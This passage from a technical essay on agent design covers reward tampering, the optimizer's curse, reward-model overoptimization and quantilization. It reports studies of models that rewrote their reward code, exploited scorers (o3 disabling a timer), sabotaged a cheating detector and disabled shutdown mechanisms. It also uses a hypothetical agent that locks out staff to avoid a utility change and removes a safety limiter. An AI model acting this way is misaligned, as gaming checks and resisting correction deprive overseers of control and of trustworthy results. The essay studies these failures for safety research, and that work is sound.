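$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

Here $q$ is the learned model, $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, and $u_q$ is the utility of that history. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

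Hibbard proves that the method works in a small example. The environment has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever it matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also replace its two observations with invented ones, but it will not, because its guesses about the third variable would get worse. The result depends on that 1% chance. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly regular environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to observe anything.

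This limitation also applies in the laboratory, because applying the utility function to a model of the world removes the gain from tampering but doesn't make tampering count as a loss. Once the agent has finished its 80 simulations, it is indifferent to overwriting the counter.

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on self-modification, dealt with the other decision, whether to judge by the present function or the future one. They compared an agent that judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then with an agent that judges every step by its function at the time of planning:

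$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)\right]$$

In both formulas, $t$ is the present step, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later steps. If the agent uses the formula with $u_{k+1}$, its best plan is to install a function that rates everything at 1, which guarantees the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install such a function. If the agent used $u_t$ instead, it would predict that its altered self would play bad chess, so it would leave its function alone.

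But $u_t$ is not enough. An agent that judges plans by its present function may still assume that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to changing how it will act in future, so it might damage its own circuitry by accident. The laboratory agent would make this mistake if it planned to delete its scheduling software at midnight and still expected to schedule jobs until morning. Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent avoids harmful changes to itself if it judges by its present function and predicts how those changes would affect its later choices. This theorem assumes that the agent knows what its actions do to itself, and it covers only changes to the agent. A footnote points out that the chess player might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. The theorem therefore rules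 out rewriting the scoring program, but the agent might still overwrite the counter.

Abram Demski informally described the same remedy in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017). The agent evaluates each imagined future with its current utility function, even when the plan would alter that function. Demski regarded this as the easy part of the problem. It is harder to direct an agent towards human values that nobody can write down, because an agent that learns those values from people can influence what they tell it.

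*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) brought the two decisions together. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The agent judges future states by its current reward function to prevent tampering with the function, and it can base reward on its beliefs about the world, as Hibbard suggested, to prevent tampering with the input. They show with causal diagrams that under certain assumptions an agent that does both has no incentive to tamper. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This would fail if, for example, other people could inspect the function, because the agent might want to change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

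### Four ways tampering passes the check

The table's last row applies only if the world model has separate variables for finished simulations and the counter. An agent that learned its model from experience may not have both. If the counter was accurate on every night of training, the agent could predict its data perfectly with a single variable. When it considers overwriting the counter, it then predicts that this variable will go to 10,000, and its present utility function gives the plan a high score.

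Even a little of this confusion can be enough. Suppose the agent puts a probability of $p$ on its utility function referring to the counter, and averages as Dewey's value learner would. The counter plan then scores

$$10{,}000p + 40(1-p)$$

which beats 80 when $p$ is above about 0.4%. The designers could make the agent much less sensitive by capping the utility at 100, since the machines cannot finish more than that in a night. The plan then scores $100p + 40(1-p)$ and wins only when $p$ is above two-thirds. A cap does not teach the agent the difference between the counter and the simulations, but it limits how much the agent can gain from confusing them.

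To learn the difference, the agent needs experience in which the counter doesn't match the finished work. For example, the staff could reset the counter at random on some training nights and let the agent see the finished files. Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that training beliefs to predict observations encourages them to track progress on the task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. Even then, the utility function has to pick out the right part of the model. Hibbard's method relies on descriptions that the agent matches to structures in its learned model, and he acknowledges that a description may match nothing or several things. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on his proposal, adds that a bad model can cause failures much simpler than tampering, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer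 may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Tampering also goes unpenalized if the designers define utility over observations. The agent may understand that only 40 simulations will finish, but its utility depends only on what it observes. Defining utility over the entire history of observations does not fix this, as *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* argues in response to one such proposal, because the function still takes in only what the agent can see. Including the agent's actions in the history helps more, because the laboratory's utility function could then deduct points for any command that writes to the counter. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward function of this kind can in principle always prevent input tampering by rewarding the agent only if it has acted that way. They also point out that this is rarely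 practical, since a designer who knew exactly how the agent should act could program it to do so.

Sometimes the agent tampers because tampering helps with the real goal. Suppose the laboratory's machines have a temperature limiter, and removing it would let the agent finish 88 simulations with a 0.5% chance of destroying the hardware. The plan is worth

$$0.995 \times 88 + 0.005 \times (-1000) = 87.56 - 5 = 82.56$$

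which beats 80. The estimate is accurate, and the agent removes the safety device because the device costs more simulations than its protection is worth to the agent.

Judging plans by the present utility function can even create this kind of incentive. Suppose the staff intend to give the agent a new utility function at midnight that counts only one project's simulations. The agent predicts that it would then finish only 50 simulations, as its present function counts them, but 80 if it locks the staff out. It should therefore lock them out, by the same standard that stopped it from rewriting its own scoring program.

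Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. If it steps on certain other squares, the agent changes the reward settings itself. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. If an agent instead judges plans by its current reward function and foresees how a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too.

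They also describe an agent that judges plans by its current reward function but assumes that this function will control all its later actions. It has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, so in the example it neither dodges the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. In the 2016 paper, the same false assumption made an agent careless about damaging itself. Here the designers build it in deliberately, and only for changes to the reward function. They therefore have to choose which kinds of change to itself the agent should foresee.

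Finally, the utility function may omit the harm, as it would if the designers had left out the penalty for destroyed hardware. Even with that penalty, the agent deducts nothing if removing the temperature limiter only shortens the chips' lives by a year. It also deducts nothing for the money another team would lose by billing its clients from a false reading on the completion counter.

Self-evaluation therefore protects only what the agent values and can represent. A more accurate world model would help an agent that confuses the counter with the simulations, but not one whose utility function rewards the tampering or omits the harm. In those cases it might make tampering more likely, because an agent that predicts well will find more plans that gain utility from it. The designers then have to change what the agent values or impose a separate constraint.

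### Experiments on tampering by trained agents

In early experiments, Leike, Martic and colleagues (*AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017) built a set of simple grid environments, each with a performance score hidden from the agent, to compare what the agent was rewarded for with what they wanted. In one, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps on a particular square, all the tomatoes look watered, but the hidden score counts only those that really are. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the set satisfactorily.

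Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024) tested whether language models that learn minor cheating go on to tamper with their own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring. Early tasks rewarded flattering a user's political views, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave the model a new task, with access to what looked like the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

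A year later, researchers were finding such behaviour in models that no experimenter had trained to cheat. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, about 30%. On a broader set of software tasks it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program. Only some of the exploits involved tampering with the measuring equipment. In one of these, o3 was asked to write a fast program. It found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the function that made the timer wait for the work to finish.

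METR also asked o3 whether the user wanted this sort of behaviour, and it answered no all ten times. This suggests that o3 could distinguish a good score from a good program. If so, it did not cheat because of a confused world model, unlike the agent that mistakes the counter for the simulations. This evidence is indirect, because a model that can answer the question afterwards may not have considered it while working. Nobody has shown that o3 scores its plans with an explicit utility function either, and METR's figures measure only how often it cheated.

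An agent that learns to tamper may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew could be exploited. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the testing software record a pass. Once the model had learned to cheat, they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways.

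In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) studied a case closer to the laboratory's temperature limiter. They gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, even when told not to interfere with it. In some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction, so 97% is not a general rate for these models. The models could gain from this tampering without falsifying any measurement, because they needed the computer to stay on to finish the task.

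## What happens when the utility estimates are wrong?

A single wrong probability made the laboratory agent overclock its machines. When an agent compares many plans, even small errors can mislead it, because the plan with the highest score often has the largest error in its favour.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose the agent compares many ways of ordering the queue, and each would finish exactly 80 simulations. Its evaluator is right on average but scores some plans too high and others too low. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, which the evaluator has almost certainly overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it also occurs when the plans differ in value.

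Let $\mu_i$ be the true utility of plan $i$ and $V_i$ its score. Call the highest-scoring plan $s$ and the truly best plan $b$. As Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the proof takes one line:

$$V_s - \mu_s \;\ge\; V_s - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because no plan is truly worth more than $b$, and the second because no plan scores higher than $s$. If the evaluator is unbiased, the error on the right averages zero, because $b$ is the best plan regardless of its score. The error on the left, for the plan the agent chooses, therefore averages at least zero, and usually more than zero.

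If every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average top score among $n$ plans is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a draw below $x$. Smith and Winkler give the results for 3 and 10 plans, and the same integral gives the others.

| Plans compared | Average score of the best one | True utility |
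|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0 |

The unit is the standard deviation of the errors. If the laboratory's evaluator is typically off by 10 simulations, the highest-rated of a thousand queue orders will appear to finish about 112, more than the machines can do in a night. This mistake is harmless if all the plans are equally good, but dangerous if the evaluator overrates a harmful one.

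The curse weakens when plans differ by much more than the errors. Smith and Winkler also considered three plans worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ equals the standard deviation of the errors, the top score is too high by 0.54 on average, and the decision maker finds the best plan 73% of the time. When $\Delta$ is three times as large, those figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The 0.54 and 0.07 come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, which made the curse look much weaker.)

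Selection for errors is also weaker when plans share the same error. If two plans' scores rest on the same mistaken assumption, both are wrong in the same direction, so comparing them doesn't select for the error. In the laboratory, every plan that raises the clock speeds depends on the same estimate of how chips fail. The agent may therefore rank those plans correctly against each other but overrate all of them compared with reordering the queue.

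Pruning low-scoring plans doesn't help if all the plans are worth 0. In that case, a low score only means that the evaluator has underrated a plan, so pruning leaves the overrated ones.

| The agent prunes scores below | Share of plans left | Average error of those left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pruned | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.37 |

As with exact pruning, the agent chooses the same plan it would have chosen without pruning, unless it prunes every plan. If it uses the time it saves to generate more plans, the optimizer's curse gets worse.

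### A check that misses one dangerous plan in a hundred

A separate safety check can remove dangerous plans that pruning by utility estimates alone would miss. Suppose the agent generates 10,000 plans, 1% of them dangerous, and the check catches 99% of the dangerous plans but wrongly removes 5% of the safe ones. It would then remove 99 of the 100 dangerous plans and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones.

| | Dangerous plans | Safe plans |
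|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | 9,900 |
| Removed | 99 | 495 |
| Left | 1 | 9,405 |

An agent that picked at random from the 9,406 remaining plans would take the dangerous one about once in 9,400 times. Argmax would be just as safe if the dangerous plan's score were unrelated to the reason it passed the check. But the check and the evaluator usually rely on the same world model, so an error that hides a plan's harm can also raise its score. When the laboratory agent wrongly estimated the risk of burnt-out chips at 1%, that error both brought overclocking under the 2% risk limit and gave it the top score, so argmax would choose it.

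More searching makes this more likely. Suppose that 5% of the dangerous plans that pass the check also score higher than any safe plan. Each dangerous plan then has a chance of $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$ of passing the check and beating the safe plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.9995^{100} \approx 4.9\%$$

when the agent generates 10,000 plans. If it generates a million, 10,000 of them are dangerous, and the chance is

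$$1 - 0.9995^{10{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The agent that picks at random still has a risk of about 1 in 9,400. If the check missed only one dangerous plan in a thousand, a tenth of the current rate, argmax would still have a 39% chance of choosing a dangerous plan from the million.

### Planners that exploit their own world models

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often longer planning turns a good plan into a bad one. They tested planners in simulation, on steering an agent through a door between two rooms and on moving a cube with a robot arm. A learned world model predicts what the scene will look like after a series of actions, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The standard planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal picture, generates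 300 more like them, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round. With the DINO-WM world model on one of the door tasks, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Through round 30, the model predicted that the plans were getting better. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

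The model's predictions were almost useless for spotting the failures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted result scored 0.51 on the door task and 0.55 on the cube task. The planner had already selected plans that were predicted to succeed, so the predictions for good and bad plans were similar. Tian and colleagues also compared an earlier plan that worked with a final plan that failed in 82 problems on these two tasks where both were available. The model rated the failing plan higher every time.

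They had more success with a check that uses different information. A small network looks at two successive predicted states and works out what movement would have led from one to the other. If the planned actions don't add up to that movement, the planner marks the plan down. On the door task this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, at little cost in time. Part of the original trouble was that some position labels in the training data were wrong, and the planner had found plans that exploited them. (Researchers disagree about whether a reflective agent would foresee this kind of failure and search differently.)

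### Go programs that search with a faulty evaluator

In Go, an opponent can deliberately look for errors in a program's evaluations. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack in which a second program learns to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won 97% of games against that year's network, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones and failed to detect that it was about to lose them, a mistake that human amateurs easily learn to avoid.

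*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the new networks defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat them. One won 91% of games with a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even though KataGo was using 65,536 search steps per move.

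For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat KataGo. A new attacker won 81% of games against the resulting version of KataGo, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence. They also tried a different type of neural network, which lost to ring attacks too.

Attackers beat KataGo less often when it searched further ahead, so search gave it some protection. A Go program has the exact rules of the game, so a deeper search can reveal that its network has misjudged a position. A planner with a learned world model lacks exact rules, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments more searching often made results worse.

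### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Developers often train a language model to give answers that score well on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict what people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the largest one.

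They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. The true reward followed the formulas

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

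with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward fell more slowly.

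Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but the pattern has also appeared in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

The most recent work adds the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain cannot exceed

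$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the chance that any answer is relevant to the question. The experiments on the effect of $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the fit was close ($R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 when the comparisons contained no noise). For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

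Because the limit set by the data grows so slowly, collecting more data is a poor way to support a harder search. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$. In best-of-$n$ sampling, $K$ is about $\log n$, so an agent choosing among a thousand times as many options needs roughly a thousand times as much feedback. These experiments used scores of written answers, though, and an evaluator of long plans may have larger errors.

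### Shrinking high scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about a plan's utility, and to combine it with what the agent expected before it calculated the score. Suppose true utilities follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_U^2$, and the errors are normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The expected utility of a plan that scores $s$ is then

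$$m + (s - m)\,\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The corrected score is closer to the mean when the errors are larger. If the prior distribution and the error variance are right, the corrected scores are no longer too high on average, even for the plan the agent chooses.

This corrects the agent's forecast, but it doesn't always change which plan the agent picks. If every plan has the same prior and the same error variance, the plans stay in the same order, so the agent picks the same one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that, in experiments, the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants to estimate a winner's value or avoid choosing the wrong option.

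The ranking of plans can change when some scores are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine have labels with large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

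In the laboratory, suppose plans are usually worth about 60, with a standard deviation of 20. Reordering the queue scores 80 with a typical error of 5, so its corrected score shrinks toward the average of 60, to 78.8. Overclocking scores 84.05 in the agent with the wrong risk estimate. If the agent correctly uses a typical error of 40 for overclocking, that score shrinks to 64.8 and the agent reorders the queue. If it uses 5 instead, the score shrinks only to 82.6 and the agent overclocks. It chooses correctly only if it uses a typical error above about 10.5, so its error estimate has to reflect how unreliable its scores are for this sort of plan.

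The prior can be wrong too. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that scores are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the prior differs from the true distribution. One solution is to learn the prior from past results, as Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Their method is for companies that run controlled experiments and launch the changes that seem to work best. An agent could learn a prior for queue orders in the same way, because it tries one every night. It would have much less data for overclocking.

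### When errors are rare but enormous

The shrinkage formula implies that the expected true reward always rises with the score, even if only slightly. Gao and colleagues note that their results contradict this, since the true reward eventually fell as the score rose. They conclude that either the errors did not follow the assumed distributions or something else also went wrong. They mainly suspect that optimization produced answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

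Heavy-tailed errors can break the assumption. An error distribution has a heavy tail if very large errors, though rare, are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose true utilities and ordinary errors both follow standard normal distributions, but the evaluator also blunders on one plan in a thousand, adding anything from 0 to 20 to that plan's score. An agent that doesn't account for these blunders will halve every score to estimate true utility.

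| Score | Utility the agent expects | Actual average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A high score usually means a good plan if the score is no more than about 5. A score above about 6 is more likely to come from a blunder in the estimate, and the plan is probably no better than average. An agent that compares ten plans will encounter a blunder about 1% of the time. If it compares a million, it will encounter about a thousand, and the top score will almost certainly be one of them. The agent would then do better to compare fewer plans.

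Shrinkage still works if the agent knows how often blunders occur and how large they can be. But blunders are rare, so the agent may have seen few or none.

### Pessimistic scores

An agent can also rank plans by a low estimate of their utility instead of an average one. Suppose it has a lower bound $L(A)$ that is never above the true utility of plan $A$. If the agent chooses the plan with the highest bound, that plan is worth at least that much. For example, if reordering the queue has a bound of 75, the agent will choose a plan worth at least 75, even if its average estimates for other plans are far too high.

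If the agent ranks plans by lower bounds on their utility, the bounds must hold for all the plans at once. If each bound is right 99% of the time, about 10,000 out of a million will be wrong, and argmax tends to pick one of those. When the errors are normally distributed, a small correction is enough. To be 99% sure that every bound holds, the agent has to subtract about 3.1 standard deviations from each score when comparing ten plans, and about 5.6 when comparing a million. With blunders of up to 20, it would have to subtract about 20 from every score, and few good plans would look worth doing.

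Since a single learned evaluator gives no bound, developers often train several and use the lowest score or penalize disagreement. Suppose five world models estimate the risk of overclocking at 1%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 12%. The lowest of the five scores is −36.4, so the agent drops the plan even though one model underestimates the risk. But if all five were trained only on nights at normal clock speeds, their estimates might range from 0.8% to 1.2%. The lowest score would then be 81.9, and the agent would overclock. An ensemble therefore doesn't help when all its members make the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimism reduced the over-optimization of reward models. In one of them, according to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

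*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a milder approach of searching for policies that balance the estimated gain against the strength of the statistical evidence for that gain. The decision maker can then give up a little of the estimated gain for more confidence in the rest.

Too much pessimism can also make the agent reject safe plans. Suppose the laboratory installs better cooling, so that the agent could safely finish 90 simulations at higher clock speeds. With no data on the new system, the five models' risk estimates range from 0% to 10%. The lowest score is $0.9 \times 90 - 100 = -19$, so the agent rejects a plan that is actually worth 90. Because it doesn't try the plan, it never collects the data that would show the plan is safe.

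The agent may even do nothing. If one model estimates an 8% chance that reordering the queue will destroy the hardware, the lowest score for that plan is $0.92 \times 80 - 80 = -6.4$. Leaving the machines idle scores 0, so the agent chooses that and loses 80 simulations a night.

### Recalibration and retraining

If an evaluator's probabilities are too low or too high, its designers can compare them with actual outcomes and adjust them. This removes a general bias, but the agent can still be wrong about the plans it chooses.

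Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 plans a 1% chance of destroying the hardware, and 10 of them would destroy it. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 plans, but all of the risk comes from 100 plans that raise the clock speeds. Each of those carries a 10% risk, while the 900 that leave the clock speeds alone carry none. The agent expects the faster plans to finish 95 simulations and the rest to finish 80, so it always chooses a faster plan and runs a 10% risk each time.

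*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and its data come from a randomized experiment. Even so, the model can recommend a treatment that is predicted to achieve at least 75% of the best possible outcome but actually achieves nothing. The model is accurate across the treatments in its data, but the optimization selects one for which its prediction is badly wrong.

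So the designers have to test the evaluator on the plans that the search selects. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this for a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions to improve the predicted result. The adjustments lead to situations that were rare or absent in the world model's training data. The model predicts these situations poorly, and small errors build up over a long plan. To fix this, the method finds out where the planner's action sequences really lead and trains the model further on the results.

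Retraining fixes the errors that the search has already found, but the next search may find others. KataGo lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of this kind of training. The agent also has to carry out bad plans to learn from them. This is acceptable in a simulator, but in the laboratory the agent would have to destroy machines by overclocking them before it learned to avoid doing so.

### Searching less

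The curse is weaker when the agent compares fewer plans, so one remedy is to stop the search early. On the door task, the planner that stopped after 11 rounds did much better than the one that continued to 30. But Tian and colleagues found the best stopping point by running every plan in a simulator. The outcomes the agent predicted kept improving, so it had no reason to stop.

Designers can also restrict the plans the agent may consider. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data. On the door task, the planner then went on to lose 37% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%, and its final success rate rose from 39% to 52%. But success fell from 64% to 61% on the cube task and from 77% to 70% on another navigation task. The limit ruled out some good plans and still allowed bad ones that combined ordinary actions in unusual ways.

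In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the system close to its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early and did not produce a higher true reward at a given distance from the original model. They warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Such a penalty can also fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the laboratory agent starts from a copy of the staff's behaviour, in which someone overwrites the completion counter on one night in a million. An evaluator that relies on the counter gives that plan a score of 10,000. If the agent raises the plan's probability to 1%, it tampers 10,000 times as often as the staff did, and the average score goes up by about 99. The KL divergence is still only about 0.08, because the agent behaves normally on the other 99% of nights. Choosing the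 better of two samples produces a larger divergence, about 0.19.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely any single plan can become. The agent draws plans from a distribution that its designers trust, such as the plans that careful staff would make. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so

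$$P(\text{dangerous plan}) \le \frac{1}{q}\,P_{\text{trusted}}(\text{dangerous plan})$$

This holds however large the evaluator's errors are, because a score of 10,000 gives a plan no better chance of being chosen than any other plan in the top fraction. For the counter, a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ would raise the chance of tampering from one in a million to at most one in 100,000.

In the filter example, one of the 9,406 remaining plans is dangerous. If the agent treats those plans as its trusted distribution, then in the worst case the dangerous plan has the top score.

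| How the agent chooses | Chance of taking the dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 1 in 9,406 |
| At random from the top 10% | about 1 in 940 |
| At random from the top 1% | about 1 in 94 |
| Argmax | Certain |

The agent gives up some utility in return when it chooses at random from the top-ranked plans instead of taking the highest-ranked one. If true utilities and errors both follow standard normal distributions, the safe plan with the highest estimate has a true utility of about 2.7 on average. A random plan from the top 1% averages about 1.9, and one from the top 10% averages about 1.2.

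The small risks also add up. If a dangerous plan that looks this good turns up every night, an agent that picks from the top 1% of plans has a 98% chance of taking one within a year. If it picks from the top 10%, the chance is still 32%.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the trusted distribution. Random sequences of computer commands would be a poor choice, because most of them do nothing useful and many of the highest-scoring ones might tamper with the counter. The staff's habits are safer, but if the staff often raise the clock speeds without checking the fans, the agent will too. The agent is also unlikely to find a much better way to run the queue if nobody on the staff would ever think of it.

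## When should an agent stop thinking along a path?

In the door experiment, the planner's results got worse after 11 rounds of search, but it could not tell from its own predictions that it should stop. An agent that can evaluate its search might be able to tell. It would treat each further step of search as an action, estimate how much the step would improve the final result, and compare that improvement with the time and computation it would take. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

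### The value of one more calculation

The idea goes back to 1968. As Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, recount, Matheson proposed choosing calculations by how much they should improve a decision, and the statistician I. J. Good independently suggested controlling a chess program's search in this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into working programs in the late 1980s. They used a quantity called the value of computation. For a calculation $c$, it is

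$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_A \widehat{EU}_c(A)\Bigr] - \max_A \widehat{EU}(A) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $\widehat{EU}(A)$ is the agent's present estimate for plan $A$ and $\widehat{EU}_c(A)$ is its estimate after the calculation. The agent doesn't know in advance what the calculation will show, so the first term is an average over the possible results.

Suppose the laboratory has bought more machines, which can finish up to 120 simulations in a night. The agent's best plan so far is worth 80, and an hour of further search has a 20% chance of turning up a plan that appears worth 110. The expected gain is

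$$0.2 \times 110 + 0.8 \times 80 - 80 = 6$$

If the search uses processors that would otherwise have finished two simulations in that hour, its value is 4 and the agent should search. If they would have finished seven, the agent should act on the plan it has.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's chapter on the subject, lists two kinds of thinking to avoid: thinking that takes more time than it is worth, and thinking that cannot make a difference. *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods* (Sproull, 1977) describes an example of the second kind, in which a travel-planning program called PEGASUS compares two flights from Chicago to Rochester, New York, that score 787.7 and 783.9. Checking the weather in Rochester first is worth only 0.1, because the program would switch flights only if the weather was bad, and in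 July it rarely is.

When a calculation concerns a plan other than the current best, its expected gain depends on how likely the new score is to exceed the best one, and by how much. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the gain as

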